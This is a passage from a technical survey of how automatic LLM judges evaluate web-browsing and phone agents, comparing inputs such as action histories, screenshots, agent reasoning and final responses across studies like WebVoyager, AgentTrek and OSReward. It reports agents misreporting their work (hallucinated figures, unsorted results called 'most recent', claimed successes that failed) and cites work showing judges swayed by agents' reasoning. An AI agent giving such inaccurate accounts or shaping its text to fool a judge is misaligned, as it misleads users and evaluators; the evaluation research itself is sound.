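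The judge also needs a description of what each entry covers. In WebVoyager, a single "Type" action clears the text box, enters the new text and presses Enter. Without one, a judge could wrongly conclude that the agent filled in a search form but never submitted it. Agents do leave forms unsubmitted, and WebJudge's prompt includes a warning that some tasks require a submission.

### Attempted and completed actions

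An action history records what the agent tried to do, which may differ from what happened. Pan and colleagues' judges all missed the error message after the failed attempt to fork a repository. The action history couldn't reveal the failure, because such an attempt can look the same in the list whether or not the site accepts it. It may even have made the mistake more likely, because the steps looked plausible and seemed to need no further checking.

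An older way of scoring phone agents has a similar weakness. It compares each action the agent proposes with the one a person took at that point, but doesn't measure whether the agent would have finished the task. Pan and colleagues tested this score on four sets of attempts, three by agents and one by people. The score ranked the large version of the Auto-UI agent above the base version, although the large version completed almost no tasks. Their judges, which also received the final screen, ranked all four sets in the same order as human reviewers.

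In *GSAR*, a method for training phone agents, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that judges relying on the action history often pass failed attempts, because different outcomes can produce similar-looking screens and the judge has no picture of the finished task to compare them with. Their judge uses the action history along with a screenshot of a successful final state, with the relevant elements marked. Such a screenshot would be harder to prepare for a live shopping site, where the correct results change from day to day.

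Other evaluators check the action history against the screenshots. WebJudge's general-purpose prompt treats an action with no visible result as a failure. The Universal Verifier of Rosset and colleagues scores in two rounds, first using only the actions and then adding screenshots. In the failed pajamas run, the first round would probably give credit for the click on "Under $40". The second could withdraw that credit, provided the verifier had selected the screenshot taken after the click.

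A judge needs to compare the page before and after an action to check the action's effect. *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation* (2026) gives a model one screenshot per step, along with the action, and asks it to describe the action's effect without guessing. Because one screenshot can't show a change, the description has to rely partly on what the action normally does, so the summary could describe a failed tap as successful.

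### Formats for recording actions

Agents control the browser in different ways, so their action histories contain different details. Xue and colleagues used three formats for the six agents in their study. WebVoyager's agent uses a fourth, in which each action refers to a number drawn on the screenshot.

| Agent | What the entry contains | What the judge needs to interpret it |
|---|---|---|
| SeeAct, Browser Use, Agent-E | The element's label or other attributes, and the action | A label that identifies one element |
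| Claude Computer Use | The action, with the coordinates of any click | The page as it looked before the click |
| Operator | The description that Operator displays | A description that matches what happened |
| WebVoyager's agent | The element's number, and the action | The screenshot with the numbers on it |

The first format is the easiest to read without an image. An entry such as `<aria-label="Email"> -> TYPE myemail@gmail.com` shows the field and the text typed into it. The format is less useful when a page has ten buttons labelled "Add to cart", because the label doesn't identify the product.

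WebVoyager's format records typed text but identifies page elements only by number. In one run, the agent looked up a Spanish word in a dictionary with the actions "Type [14]; sostenibilidad" and "Click [20]". These actions show the word but not what the agent clicked. In another run, the agent was looking for a flight on 22 January but clicked 22 December. A judge would need the matching screenshot to detect the error, because the element's number doesn't show the date.

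Coordinates are even harder to interpret without the screenshot, so they are useless to a judge that reads captions. Pan and colleagues' GPT-4V judge had much the same problem, because it usually received only the last screenshot and most clicks happen on earlier pages. This may help explain why the caption-based judges did about as well as GPT-4V on Android, where the agents worked from images.

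WebJudge can lose the same information when it discards screenshots. If the page before a click scored too low to keep, the click's coordinates refer to an image the judge doesn't have. Even so, WebJudge with o4-mini agreed with humans on 87.0% of attempts by Claude Computer Use 3.5. It agreed on 85.3% to 89.3% of attempts by the three agents with element labels, all of which had similar success rates. If coordinates made judging harder, the effect was too small to show up in this comparison.

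Operator's descriptions are readable, but Operator itself produces them, so they may reflect what it meant to do rather than what it did. On a task to find black blazers, Operator tried to select black, chose blue by mistake, and then corrected itself. If the first description had said "select black", a judge without the screenshot would have had no sign of the error. Descriptions can also leave out the result of an action. Operator failed to set a flight-arrival slider to the required hours, and an entry that said only "drag the slider" would omit the times it was set to.

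How much screenshots help depends on the question the judge has to answer. *RiOSWorld* (2025), a benchmark for risky behaviour by computer-use agents, compared verdicts with and without screenshots and generally found little difference, except in tasks involving office software and user accounts. In the account tasks, the judge needed images to verify where the agent meant to click and type.

### WebVoyager's judge without the action history

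WebVoyager gave the action history to its human evaluators but not to its automatic judge. The judge's prompt still requires it to assess whether the agent's actions match the instructions, so it has to infer those actions from the screenshots, described in the prompt as "visual proof of the actions taken".

Some errors are visible without the action history. WebVoyager reports that agents sometimes typed into the wrong text box, or left a flight search on round trip when the user wanted a one-way ticket. If the judge receives all the screenshots, at least one should show the mistake.

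Skipped steps are harder to detect without the action history. WebVoyager describes agents that are asked for the cheapest product and name a cheap one already on the screen, without sorting the results. A judge with the action history can look for a sorting step. WebVoyager's judge doesn't receive the history, so it has to rely on the setting of a small "sort by" menu, which may no longer be visible in the last three screenshots. It therefore probably passes some failed attempts on tasks that ask for the cheapest or newest item.

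It could also make the judge reject successful runs. The prompt tells the judge not to assume anything the screenshots don't show, so a completed step that leaves no visible trace may not count.

The published results can't separate these effects. When given all the screenshots, the judge disagreed with the human labels on 44 of 300 attempts. If the human-labeled success rate on those tasks matched the overall rate of 59.1%, the judge wrongly passed about 21 attempts and wrongly rejected about 23. The missing list could have contributed to both kinds of error. Xue and colleagues attribute this judge's false positives mainly to false statements in the agents' final responses.

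WebVoyager probably didn't leave out the action history to save tokens, because 15 short lines of text use far fewer tokens than 15 screenshots. The history might not have helped the judge much, though, unless the judge's screenshots kept the element numbers that WebVoyager's actions refer to.

### Evidence from phone agents

The largest set of relevant results comes from phone agents. In August 2026, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* compared six judging methods, each with five models, on 931 attempts in 68 Android apps. Human annotators had marked 52.8% of the attempts as successful.

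The benchmark varies the screenshots, the lists of screen elements and the agent's reasoning, but it never removes the actions. Even its "screenshots only" setting includes the text of each action. It also doesn't test before-and-after pairs of screenshots, although the annotators could view them. However, its simple baseline judge receives the actions in order, with each screenshot placed after its step. The default limit of 48 screenshots is enough to include every screenshot from 98.7% of attempts, so the judge could usually compare neighbouring screens itself.

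Comparing two of the other methods comes closer to testing the effect of the action history. The method from the A3 benchmark gives the judge the last screenshot and a text description of the elements on that screen. The method adapted from AgentRewardBench gives it the last screenshot, a list of elements and a step-by-step summary of the attempt. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

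| Judge model | Recall, last screen | Recall, with step summary | False positives, last screen | False positives, with step summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 82.9% | 95.3% | 20% | 27% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.9% | 75.2% | 7% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.7% | 91.7% | 17% | 13% |
| GLM-4.6V | 70.5% | 94.5% | 13% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.7% | 87.4% | 11% | 13% |

With the summary, all five models recognised more of the successes, and their accuracy was 3.4 to 8.8 percentage points higher. Four of the five also judged more failed runs to be successful, which fits Zhang and colleagues' warning. Both results probably occur because the summary provides evidence of steps that the last screen doesn't show, but the judge can't always tell whether those steps worked. The prompts also differ, and the summary may include the agent's reasoning, so the results can't be attributed to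 the actions alone.

In some cases, judges also misread the actions they receive. In one attempt, the agent added songs to a playing queue through a menu but never opened the queue, so no screenshot showed the result. The attempt had succeeded, but at least four of the five methods taken from existing benchmarks rejected it. In another attempt, the agent typed a note and its filename but never saved the file, and at least four of the five methods passed it. Three of the five receive actions in some form, so at least two of those three were wrong each time.

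Better evidence of the final state would settle such cases. Sun and colleagues' VeriCUA verifier used the app's playback database to confirm a similar playing queue after two other judges had rejected the attempt. In another attempt, which both of those judges had passed, the agent reported recording one video, but VeriCUA found three clips on the device.

The mobile benchmark also tested whether actions can guide the choice of screenshots. One version of the baseline judge favored screenshots from informative steps, such as typing text or switching apps, while another chose them at even intervals. With a limit of eight screenshots, the action-based version judged 89.3% of attempts correctly and the evenly spaced version 89.6%. Both still had the text of the actions, which may have made up for some of the missing images.

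Another way to combine actions and screenshots is to draw each action on its screenshot. *Bel* (2026) found that this clearly helped a model choose an agent's next step from several candidates. Describing the actions only in text gave little of the benefit, and adding the screenshot with click coordinates gave more. Only drawing the action on the image gave the full benefit, because the model could then see what lay under the mark.

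The benefit is less clear for judging whole attempts. In the mobile benchmark, a method from SPA-Bench that draws red dots where the agent tapped reached 90.6% accuracy with GPT-5-mini, compared with 90.8% for the baseline, which describes the actions in text. With Qwen2.5-VL, the figures were 80.1% and 85.7%. The two methods also use different prompts, so the dots may not have caused the lower accuracy.

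These effects probably point the same way in browsers, but their size may differ. Taps and typed text resemble actions on websites, and browsing agents also take steps whose effects later disappear from view. But phone tasks often change a setting or a stored item, whereas many web tasks depend on filters and search results. Most of the phone attempts were also much shorter than Operator's. In a long attempt, the action history could help a judge find the decisive step, or could make it harder to find among repeated clicks. AgentRewardBench doesn't settle this for the web, because it included the actions in every version when it compared page inputs.

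## The agent's intermediate reasoning

An action history lists what the agent did but not why. Many agents also write a short explanation before each action, describing the page, the plan and any problem they have noticed. Of the three 2024 judges, only AgentTrek's was designed to read these explanations, and it receives little other evidence.

### What reasoning adds to the record

Reasoning can explain actions that are unclear on their own. AgentTrek's agent refers to page elements by number, so its first action in a failed attempt to reserve a table in Boston was `click('52')`. The agent had just written that it needed to click the location field. Without that sentence, a judge with no view of the page couldn't tell whether element 52 was the location field, a cookie notice or an advertisement.

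The same run shows how reasoning can help a judge find the first error. At step 5 the calendar showed October 2024, and the agent planned to press "Previous month" until it reached April, then issued `click('517')`. At step 6, after seeing the result, it wrote that it had pressed "Next month" by mistake. A judge that reads both steps can trace the wrong click to step 5, although nothing written at step 5 reveals it. Finding the first error is necessary for reusing the correct part of a failed attempt as training data, because it shows where that part ends.

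Reasoning can also explain why an agent skipped a step. An agent that doesn't sort job listings may note that the site already shows the newest first, and the judge can then check this in the screenshots.

Some verdicts depend on where the agent got its answer. *OSReward* (Sun et al.) counts an answer as a failure if the agent didn't find or verify it in the environment, even if it is correct. An agent's reasoning may show that it answered from memory, while its clicks look like an ordinary search.

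The reasoning and actions in an average AgentTrek attempt took fewer tokens than one 720p screenshot, according to the earlier cost estimate. Judging agents that write more would be more expensive.

The failures in *OSReward* suggest that the agent's text helps to expose reasoning and planning errors, which annotators found in 86% of the failed attempts. On the benchmark's hardest attempts, judges caught these errors more easily than misread screens or wrongly executed actions. Sun and colleagues point out that a bad plan is visible in the agent's text. The text usually doesn't reveal that the agent has misread the screen, because the agent hasn't noticed the mistake.

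### AgentTrek's validation

Xu and colleagues reviewed 1,081 trajectories by hand and produced a validation set of 558, with written justifications for the human verdicts. The GPT-4o judge agreed with the humans on 84.0% of these. If the judge and the humans passed similar shares of the attempts, between 35% and 65%, Cohen's kappa would be 0.65 to 0.68. That is close to the 0.70 that WebVoyager's judge reached with every screenshot, and a good result for a judge that was probably given no pages.

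One reason to be careful with this result is that the paper doesn't explain how 1,081 trajectories became 558. If the reviewers set aside the attempts that were hard to decide, the remaining ones would also have been easier for the judge.

The agent also had the unusual help of a tutorial. In a test on 400 tasks, it produced 208 effective attempts with the tutorial's instructions and 63 with only the goal. The instructions described what should happen at each step, and the agent often compared the page with them in its reasoning. An agent without a tutorial may give a less reliable account of its progress, which could be one reason AgentTrek's judge agreed with humans much less often on Online-Mind2Web.

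AgentTrek's table lists the 84.0% beside three scores for the judges in Autonomous Evaluation: 80.6%, 82.1% and 74.4%. Those three scores come from WebArena, with different tasks, a different agent, and hand-written tests instead of human reviewers. A judge that always answered "failure" would score about 85% on the WebArena attempts, but probably nearer 60% on AgentTrek's, since about 40% of its replays succeeded. The table therefore can't show which judge is better. Even if the data were comparable, a lead of 1.9 points over the best of the three would be within sampling error for sets of 558 and 812 attempts.

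Xu and colleagues also write that their judge often applies stricter criteria than the human reviewers, and refer to an appendix for the analysis. The appendix repeats the accuracy figures and adds a confusion matrix, which counts each combination of human and automatic verdict. Such a matrix can show that the judge wrongly rejected more attempts than it wrongly passed, but not why, and the appendix doesn't discuss any individual disagreement.

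Strict criteria are an unlikely explanation because the prompt is lenient. It lets the judge pass an agent that misses a save, leaves a subtask unfinished, writes a review without posting it, or almost reaches the goal and then repeats useless actions. It is strict mainly about agents that can't log in or get stuck in a loop near the start.

If the judge did reject more attempts than the humans, missing evidence seems a more likely cause. The agent may have succeeded without describing the result in its reasoning, and a judge without screenshots would have had no other way to confirm the success. The human reviewers may also have been even more lenient than the judge was prompted to be.

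Wrongly rejecting an attempt wastes the money spent producing it, which is far more than the cost of judging it. Producing a thousand attempts cost $215.36, and judging them cost $3.10. Counting the attempts that failed the check, AgentTrek reports a cost of $0.55 for each attempt kept, of which judging accounts for less than one cent.

If a better judge recognised more real successes and raised the share of attempts kept from 39.9% to 45%, the cost of each kept attempt would fall to about $0.49. That saving would be several times the judge's entire cost. But screenshots might not be the cheapest way to achieve it. At the earlier estimate of 3.6 cents per attempt for 12 screenshots, the share kept would have to reach about 46% to cover the cost of the images. Screenshots could still be worth the cost if they kept failed attempts out of the training data, a benefit this calculation leaves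 out.

### When the agent is wrong about the page

An agent's reasoning reflects what it believes about the page, so a judge that relies on it can repeat the agent's mistakes. AgentRewardBench reports such cases. In one, the agent picked the wrong item from a grid, and its reasoning led the judge to accept the choice. In another, the judge wrongly concluded that the agent had applied a filter.

A sentence in the agent's reasoning is weaker evidence the more often the agent would write it when it is false. Suppose a price filter works in half of all runs, and the agent writes "the price filter is on" in 95% of those runs. If the agent checks the page first, it might write the same sentence in only 5% of the runs where the filter fails. Reading the sentence then raises the judge's estimate of the probability that the filter worked from 50% to 95%. But if the agent writes the sentence out of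 habit after clicking, it will also write it in 95% of the failed runs, and the estimate stays at 50%.

An agent's statement that it made a mistake is usually better evidence than its statement that a step worked, because it is unlikely to report pressing the wrong button unless it saw a sign of this on the page. A judge could therefore use the agent's reasoning mainly to find problems, and require a screenshot before accepting that a step worked. AgentTrek's judge doesn't receive images, so it can't check steps against screenshots.

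The agent and the judge in AgentTrek also used the same version of GPT-4o, so they may have shared some weaknesses. In the Boston run, the agent miscounted the months between April and October 2024. A judge built on the same model might make the same mistake, or accept the agent's figure without checking it. Xu and colleagues did not compare their judge with one built on a different model.

Newer judges still have trouble with records that make a failed attempt look finished. Sun and colleagues collected 284 especially difficult attempts, most of which human annotators had disagreed on. The best of 27 judging models, Claude Opus 4.8, judged 69.7% of them correctly, roughly what it would have scored by always answering "failure". These attempts would be hard to judge from any evidence, so the agents' text can't explain all the errors. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) provides more direct evidence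 that the text matters, finding that judges' verdicts shift towards success when only the agent's reasoning changes.

### What happens without the reasoning

The simplest response is to leave the reasoning out. Sun and colleagues tested this on judges that normally received the last five screenshots and the reasoning and action text for every step. They removed the reasoning alone, then both the reasoning and the actions.

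| Removed from the input | Change in accuracy | Verdicts that changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −1.8 points | 11.6% | about 7% | about 5% |
| Reasoning and actions | −7.2 points | 22.7% | about 15% | about 8% |

The last two columns can be calculated from the others. Every changed verdict goes either from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so the two shares add up to the total share of changed verdicts, and the difference between them is the loss in accuracy.

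Removing the reasoning corrected almost as many verdicts as it made wrong. The small average loss therefore understates the effect on individual attempts, which matters when each verdict decides whether an attempt becomes training data. Some of these changes are random, though. When the same judge ran twice on the same input with random sampling, 6–9% of its verdicts changed.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the actions carry more information than the reasoning. That is probably right, especially on the web, where removing both did several times as much damage as it did on average and where typed words often reveal what the agent was trying to do. But they didn't test removing the actions while keeping the reasoning. Agents often name their next action in their reasoning, so the reasoning might have made up for much of the loss.

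They also argue that judges are lenient because they rely far more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Varying the number of screenshots from one to sixteen barely changed accuracy, but the judge always had at least one, whereas the text test removed all the text. That text also included the agent's actions, which record what it tried to do, so the test removed more than the agent's opinion of how things went.

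The human labels may also favour judges that see the agent's reasoning. The *OSReward* annotators read every thought, action and screenshot before giving a verdict, so a judge without the thoughts lacked evidence the annotators had used, including any remarks that had misled them.

Judges remain lenient even when they don't see the agent's explanations. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha et al., 2025) gave judges only the task, the screenshots and the actions from about 1,300 attempts on VisualWebArena and the desktop benchmark OSWorld. Depending on the model, the judges passed between 22% and 66% of the attempts that the benchmarks' tests counted as failures. They sometimes wrote their own justifications for the agent's flawed behaviour.

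Andrade and colleagues got a larger improvement by changing the procedure. They first had the model describe what a good attempt would involve, based only on the task and the starting screen, and then had it judge the attempt with that description in its prompt. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of failures it caught rose from 55% to 76%, while the share of successes it recognised fell from 94% to 88%. WebJudge's key points serve a similar purpose, but WebJudge writes them without seeing the website.

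How much the agent's reasoning helps a judge depends on what else the judge receives. In *OSReward*, judges that had screenshots and a full list of actions lost little accuracy on average without the reasoning. Without it, AgentTrek's judge would be left with entries such as `click('52')`.

### Agents that don't provide reasoning

A judge can read reasoning only if the agent's developer makes it available. Xue and colleagues' 2025 comparison of judges reports results for AgentTrek's judge on SeeAct, Agent-E and Browser Use, but leaves the entries for Operator and both versions of Claude Computer Use blank. The first three agents are open-source, so evaluators can record whatever the model writes.

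Operator did not provide its reasoning. The paper doesn't explain why some of Claude's reasoning is missing, but the team had turned off thinking mode in Claude Computer Use 3.7 to save money. Reasoning can therefore be missing because of the evaluation team's settings as well as the developer's policy.

Evaluators who run the agent themselves have better access to its reasoning. The attempts in *OSReward*, from 2026, come from agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen, and include a written thought for each step. These agents ran on the researchers' own infrastructure, so their records don't show what a customer of a finished browsing product would receive.

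Sun and colleagues note that the models behind their agents also differ in how much they write. A product may show a summary instead of the full reasoning, and a summary that covers only the plan could leave out a remark that a button didn't respond. An agent that reports its problems could then score worse than an equally capable one that doesn't.

Withholding the reasoning from the judge for every agent is safer for a leaderboard, because agents may differ in whether they provide reasoning and in what form. A developer who filters training data from a single agent doesn't have this problem, because every attempt includes reasoning in the same form.

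### Reasoning inside the action history

Autonomous Evaluation was designed to take the agent's actions as input without the reasoning behind them, but the version that Lù and colleagues ran on AgentRewardBench received both. The judge scored there therefore had more information than the original, but the agent's mistaken beliefs could also mislead it more easily.

WebJudge's results on AgentRewardBench have the same problem, since the action histories it was given there also included the agent's reasoning. Xue and colleagues explain this only in an appendix, while in the main text they describe the judge as "relying solely on screenshots and action history".

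Both judges received reasoning on AgentRewardBench, so neither had an advantage in this respect. Comparisons across datasets are less safe because Xue and colleagues added no separate reasoning to the action histories on Online-Mind2Web. A difference between a judge's results on the two datasets could come from the extra text, the tasks, the agents or the human labels.

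## The agent's final response

An agent's reasoning explains its steps, but its final response is what the user receives. When the task is to find a fact, an agent that reports the wrong answer has failed, even if it opened the right page.

In one case from Rosset and colleagues, an agent had to look up how well an image-captioning model performs. It opened the abstract of the relevant paper, which reports a 2.8% improvement in CIDEr, a measure of caption quality, but told the user the improvement was 6.2%. The screenshots and clicks look like those of a successful attempt, and only the response contains the error.

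An agent can also find the answer but fail to report it. On a task about neighbourhood maps of Brooklyn, the agent reached the right page of the MTA, New York's transit authority, and extracted the names of the maps, but never listed them for the user. One outside annotator first thought this attempt was close to correct. After reading the verifier's explanation, the annotator began to distinguish between "found the info" and "delivered the info".

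Sometimes the response alone shows that the agent failed. He and colleagues describe an agent that had to find the number of teams in football's Scottish Premiership and the start time of Hibernian's latest match. It answered that there were 12 teams and that finding the start time would require further interaction with the website. A judge can tell from this answer, without a screenshot, that the agent didn't finish the task.

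### Three types of task

Some tasks need no answer, so the WebArena prompt in Autonomous Evaluation describes three types of task and specifies when the judge should consider the response.

| Type of task | What the user wants | What the judge should check |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | A fact, such as a product detail or a comparison of routes | Whether the response contains the information or states that it is unavailable, and whether the actions were sufficient |
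| Site navigation | A particular page | The actions and the final page |
| Content modification | A change to content or settings | The actions and the final page |

According to the prompt, the evaluator doesn't need to consider the response for the last two types. This is sensible, because an agent can claim to have changed a setting when it hasn't. A small drawback is that an agent would pass if it placed an order and then told the user that the order had failed, and the user might order the item again.

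The tasks have no type labels, so the judge has to infer each task's type, and some tasks fit two. For example, one Online-Mind2Web task is to identify the open issue with the most comments in a trending code repository. Opening the issue is enough if the judge treats this as navigation, but if the judge treats it as information seeking, the agent also has to name the issue in its response.

The distinction matters most when an agent returns no response, in which case Pan and colleagues enter "N/A" in the response slot. Taken literally, their prompt then requires the judge to fail every information-seeking task, even if the right fact is on the screen. Their prompt for Android phones has the same slot but doesn't mention the three task types, so the judge decides how much the response matters.

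### WebVoyager's rules for conflicts

WebVoyager's judge always receives the response, and its prompt has two rules for when the response and the screenshots differ. If the two contradict each other, the judge should trust the screenshots. If the response contains something the screenshots don't show, the judge should "choose to believe the content".

The WebVoyager paper doesn't explain the second rule, but a plausible reason is that the screenshots don't include everything the agent reads. When a click downloads a PDF, for example, WebVoyager's software extracts the text and gives it to the agent, so a correct answer from the PDF may never appear on the screen. A judge that receives only the last screenshot will also miss facts that the agent collected on earlier pages. Without the second rule, a judge might reject many correct answers.

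The second rule also lets invented answers pass. Suppose the task is to find Qatar Airways' economy baggage allowance, and the correct figure is 30 kg. An agent that opens the right page but misreads it and answers 25 kg fails, because the screenshot contradicts its answer. If another agent guesses 25 kg without opening the page, it passes because no screenshot contradicts the guess.

The number of screenshots the judge receives affects which rule applies. If they don't include the page that contradicts the response, the second rule applies instead of the first. Sun and colleagues describe a phone agent's attempt where the answer read well, but a map 18 steps before the end showed a closer park than the one the agent chose. Two of three judges passed the attempt. A judge that follows WebVoyager's rules and gets only the last 15 screenshots, as in some later versions of the protocol, would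 not receive that map.

Neither rule helps when the answer is accurate but incomplete. In another example from He and colleagues, the task was to report the number of quizzes in a Coursera course, but the agent gave the number for only the first module. The screenshot supports that number, so to reject the attempt, the judge has to check whether the answer covers the whole course, as the task required.

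### The CarMax and job-search answers

Xue and colleagues illustrate the problem with two attempts by Browser Use. The first task was to see Nissan and Honda cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan, on the website of the car dealer CarMax. The agent answered that it had found some, but its list included a 2017 Honda Civic in Kenosha, Wisconsin, which is across Lake Michigan from Kentwood, and a 2022 Honda Civic in Murrieta, California.

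WebVoyager's first rule should be enough to reject this attempt, because the screenshot shows that the cars are elsewhere. The judge could even find the error from the response alone, which names both towns. If the judge passed this attempt, it either overlooked the locations or gave too much weight to the opening sentence.

The second task was to check the most recent full-time jobs in medical health and safety that require one to three years of experience. In this attempt, the agent never sorted the results, but it still introduced them in its response as "the most recent" jobs, starting with an onsite medical representative position.

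That claim is unsupported but could be true, because the site might list new jobs first by default. If the screenshots show neither the sort order nor the posting dates, the judge should accept the claim under WebVoyager's second rule. A judge with the action history could at least detect that the agent never sorted the list.

Xue and colleagues don't report the WebVoyager judge's verdicts on these two attempts, but over all the attempts its verdicts matched human labels less often than WebJudge's did. They name hallucinated responses as a primary reason, which frequently led the judge to pass failed attempts. But they publish neither the judge's false-positive rate nor the share of false positives that involved a false claim in the response, and they didn't rerun the judge without the response. Their explanation is plausible, but it rests on reading individual attempts.

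Xue and colleagues are more cautious about other teams' published scores. Several agents had reported success rates of around 90% on WebVoyager, and Browser Use's score came from WebVoyager's automatic judge. On Online-Mind2Web, human annotators found that Browser Use succeeded on 30% of tasks. Xue and colleagues suggest that hallucinated responses may have contributed to the high WebVoyager scores, but they didn't re-evaluate the attempts behind those scores.

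Easier tasks account for some of the difference. Xue and colleagues built an agent that searches Google, opens one of the results and does nothing else on the site. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web.

A later comparison holds the tasks constant. Rosset and colleagues scored the same WebVoyager attempts by Fara-7B with two judges. WebVoyager's own judge passed 74.6% of them, and the Universal Verifier passed 37.9%. The verifier also rejects many real successes, so the true rate is probably somewhere in between. Suppose it passes a share *f* of failures and misses a share *m* of successes. If the true success rate is *p*, the verifier passes

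(1 − *m*)*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)

of all attempts. Its error rates on the two human-labelled sets were *f* = 1% and *m* = 32% on one, and *f* = 8% and *m* = 31% on the other. Setting the expression equal to 37.9% gives a true rate of 55% or 49%. If either pair of error rates applies here, WebVoyager's judge overestimated the agent by about 20 to 26 percentage points.

This supports the suspicion that some published scores were too high, but it doesn't show that the agent's response inflated them. The Universal Verifier also reads the response, so reading it doesn't by itself make a judge lenient.

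The verdicts also depend on the judging model. When Rosset and colleagues ran WebVoyager's judge on GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o, with the same prompt, it passed far fewer failed attempts but also rejected more successful ones. GPT-5.2 may detect more contradictions, or it may be less likely to follow the instruction to believe unsupported claims.

### Leaving the response out

WebJudge avoids these problems by not taking the response as input. It can therefore evaluate SeeAct, which doesn't return a response, on the same evidence as the other agents. False claims in other agents' responses can't affect its verdicts. On the job-search task, it would find no sorting step in the action history. On the CarMax task, it would have to rely on the listings and location settings in the screenshots it kept.

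The drawback is that a misreported answer can go unnoticed. WebJudge would probably pass the agent that found the right paper but reported 6.2%, because the correct figure was on the screen. It could also pass the agent that found the Brooklyn maps but never listed them. How often this happens can't be measured from the Online-Mind2Web labels, because the annotators didn't see the response either.

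How much the final response matters depends on the task and the product. Roughly a third of the 20 sample tasks that Xue and colleagues print require the agent to report a fact, such as the identification a passenger needs on an Amtrak train. Most of the others require it to open, filter or create something. For some of the factual tasks, such as calculating a FedEx shipping rate, the final page also displays the answer. If the agent misreported the rate, a user watching the browser would still see the right one, but a user who reads only the agent's message would not.

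It is also unclear how many false positives this remedy prevents with a newer model. In Rosset and colleagues' tests with GPT-5.2, WebJudge's false-positive rate was only two or three percentage points lower than that of WebVoyager's judge, and it missed more successes. The two judges also differ in their prompts, screenshots and use of the action history, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of withholding the response. But it gives little reason to think that the response must be withheld from a strong model.

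### Checking each claim against the screenshots

Several later judges again read the response but don't assume it is accurate. *Fara-7B* (2025), which introduced the agent of that name, describes three verifiers for selecting training data. One reads only text and checks whether the response answers the question. Another receives the response with the most relevant screenshots, and checks whether the two are fully consistent and whether the screenshots appear to satisfy the task.

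A lenient judge could call a guess about a page the agent never opened "consistent", because no screenshot contradicts it. Requiring the screenshots to support every claim prevents this.

*WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov et al., 2026), a training environment with nearly 300,000 web tasks, splits the check in two. Its judge first looks for evidence of each fact the task requires in the selected screenshots, one fact at a time, without considering the response. It then checks the response against the screenshots in a separate step meant to catch hallucinations. This reverses WebVoyager's second rule, since a claim that the screenshots don't support counts against the agent. An attempt earns a reward only if it meets every criterion.

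One of their examples shows that requiring the screenshots to support the answer isn't enough. The task was to find out which food groups the Whole30 diet eliminates and why it eliminates each one. The agent listed the groups correctly but gave only general reasons, such as identifying food sensitivities. Without a rubric, the judge passed the answer because it judged that the screenshots supported all of it. With a rubric that listed the reasons as a separate item, the judge failed the answer because neither the screenshots nor the agent gave a reason for each group. The human verdict was also failure.

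Bai and colleagues tested three judging models on 80 attempts with human labels, and the rubric raised precision for all three. It lowered recall for GPT-4o because some of the rubrics were too strict. Bai and colleagues accept this trade-off for training, where counting a failure as a success reinforces bad behavior. The test compared judging with and without a rubric, so it doesn't show how much the separate check of the response contributed.

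The Universal Verifier compares the response with the screenshots too. Its designers found that a judge given the screenshots may use them to justify claims the agent had no basis for. This is one reason the verifier scores the attempt from the text of the actions before it uses any images. A difference between this score and the one given with the images marks a claim for closer inspection.

People fill in gaps in the same way. One task involved UPS Access Points, shops where customers can collect and drop off parcels. The agent identified the locations and listed plausible UPS services, and an annotator gave it credit. The annotator later rechecked the screenshots and realised that none of them showed those services.

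Evidence can also concern something other than what the agent recommends. On a house-cleaning task, the agent filtered for weekly cleaning on one platform but recommended a cleaner it had found through another source. Nothing confirmed that this cleaner offered weekly visits. A judge that only checks whether the word "weekly" appears in a screenshot would miss this.

Requiring support can lead a judge to reject correct answers, because a correct answer can lack a screenshot. WebVoyager's PDF text is one example, and an agent that works from page text can read items outside the visible area. When an answer needs a calculation, such as adding two prices, the result may not appear on any page, so the judge has to check the arithmetic. An answer that something is unavailable is even harder to verify, since one empty results page doesn't show that the agent searched properly. A judge with stricter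 evidence requirements therefore needs a more complete record.

### Three judges and their own agents

The response is the only text by the agent that WebVoyager's judge is designed to receive, so if a model favours text in its own style, that preference would affect the verdict most directly through the response. WebVoyager built agents on three models and had each model judge all three agents. The table gives the success rates.

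| Judge | Agent built on GPT-4V | Agent built on Claude 3 Opus | Agent built on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | **57.1%** | 52.8% | 55.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 55.1% | **61.6%** | 54.9% |
| GPT-4o | 63.0% | 55.4% | **64.1%** |

Each judge ranked the agent built on its own model first. WebVoyager reports that Claude clearly preferred its own agent and that the other two judges showed some bias toward theirs.

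The evidence is weak for the two GPT models. GPT-4V scored its own agent 1.6 points higher than GPT-4o's, a difference of about ten of the 643 tasks, and GPT-4o scored its own agent 1.1 points higher, or about seven tasks. Differences this small could easily come from chance. Human evaluators gave the GPT-4V agent a success rate of 59.1%, slightly higher than the rate GPT-4V gave it.

Claude's lead of 6.5 points is about 42 tasks. The other two judges both ranked its agent last, and there is evidence of a real weakness on Google Flights. By GPT-4V's verdicts, Claude's agent succeeded on 15.1% of the tasks there and GPT-4V's agent on 51.6%, which accounts for more than half of the overall gap between the two agents. WebVoyager reports, from a review of the attempts, that Claude's agent had trouble entering basic flight information.

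A real difference in quality between the agents should shift all three judges' scores in the same direction, so it can't explain why they disagree about which agent is best. But it makes it hard to tell which judge is biased. If the agent built on GPT-4V really was the best, GPT-4V was right to rank it first. Human labels for all three agents would settle this, but WebVoyager reports them only for the GPT-4V agent.

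A judge can also overrate an agent built on the same model without preferring its style, because the two may make the same mistakes. GPT-4o's agent often failed to select "one way" for one-way flights, mistakenly treating a departure date alone as enough. A GPT-4o judge might make the same mistake and pass the attempt. The result would look like self-preference in the table, and removing the response wouldn't fix it.

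AgentRewardBench allows a better test because it has human labels for every agent. Its GPT-4o judge used accessibility trees to score agents built on different models, and Xue and colleagues reprint the resulting success rates. Subtracting the human success rates from these gives the judge's overestimate for each agent in percentage points.

| Agent's model | VisualWebArena | WebArena | WorkArena++ |
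|---|---|---|---|
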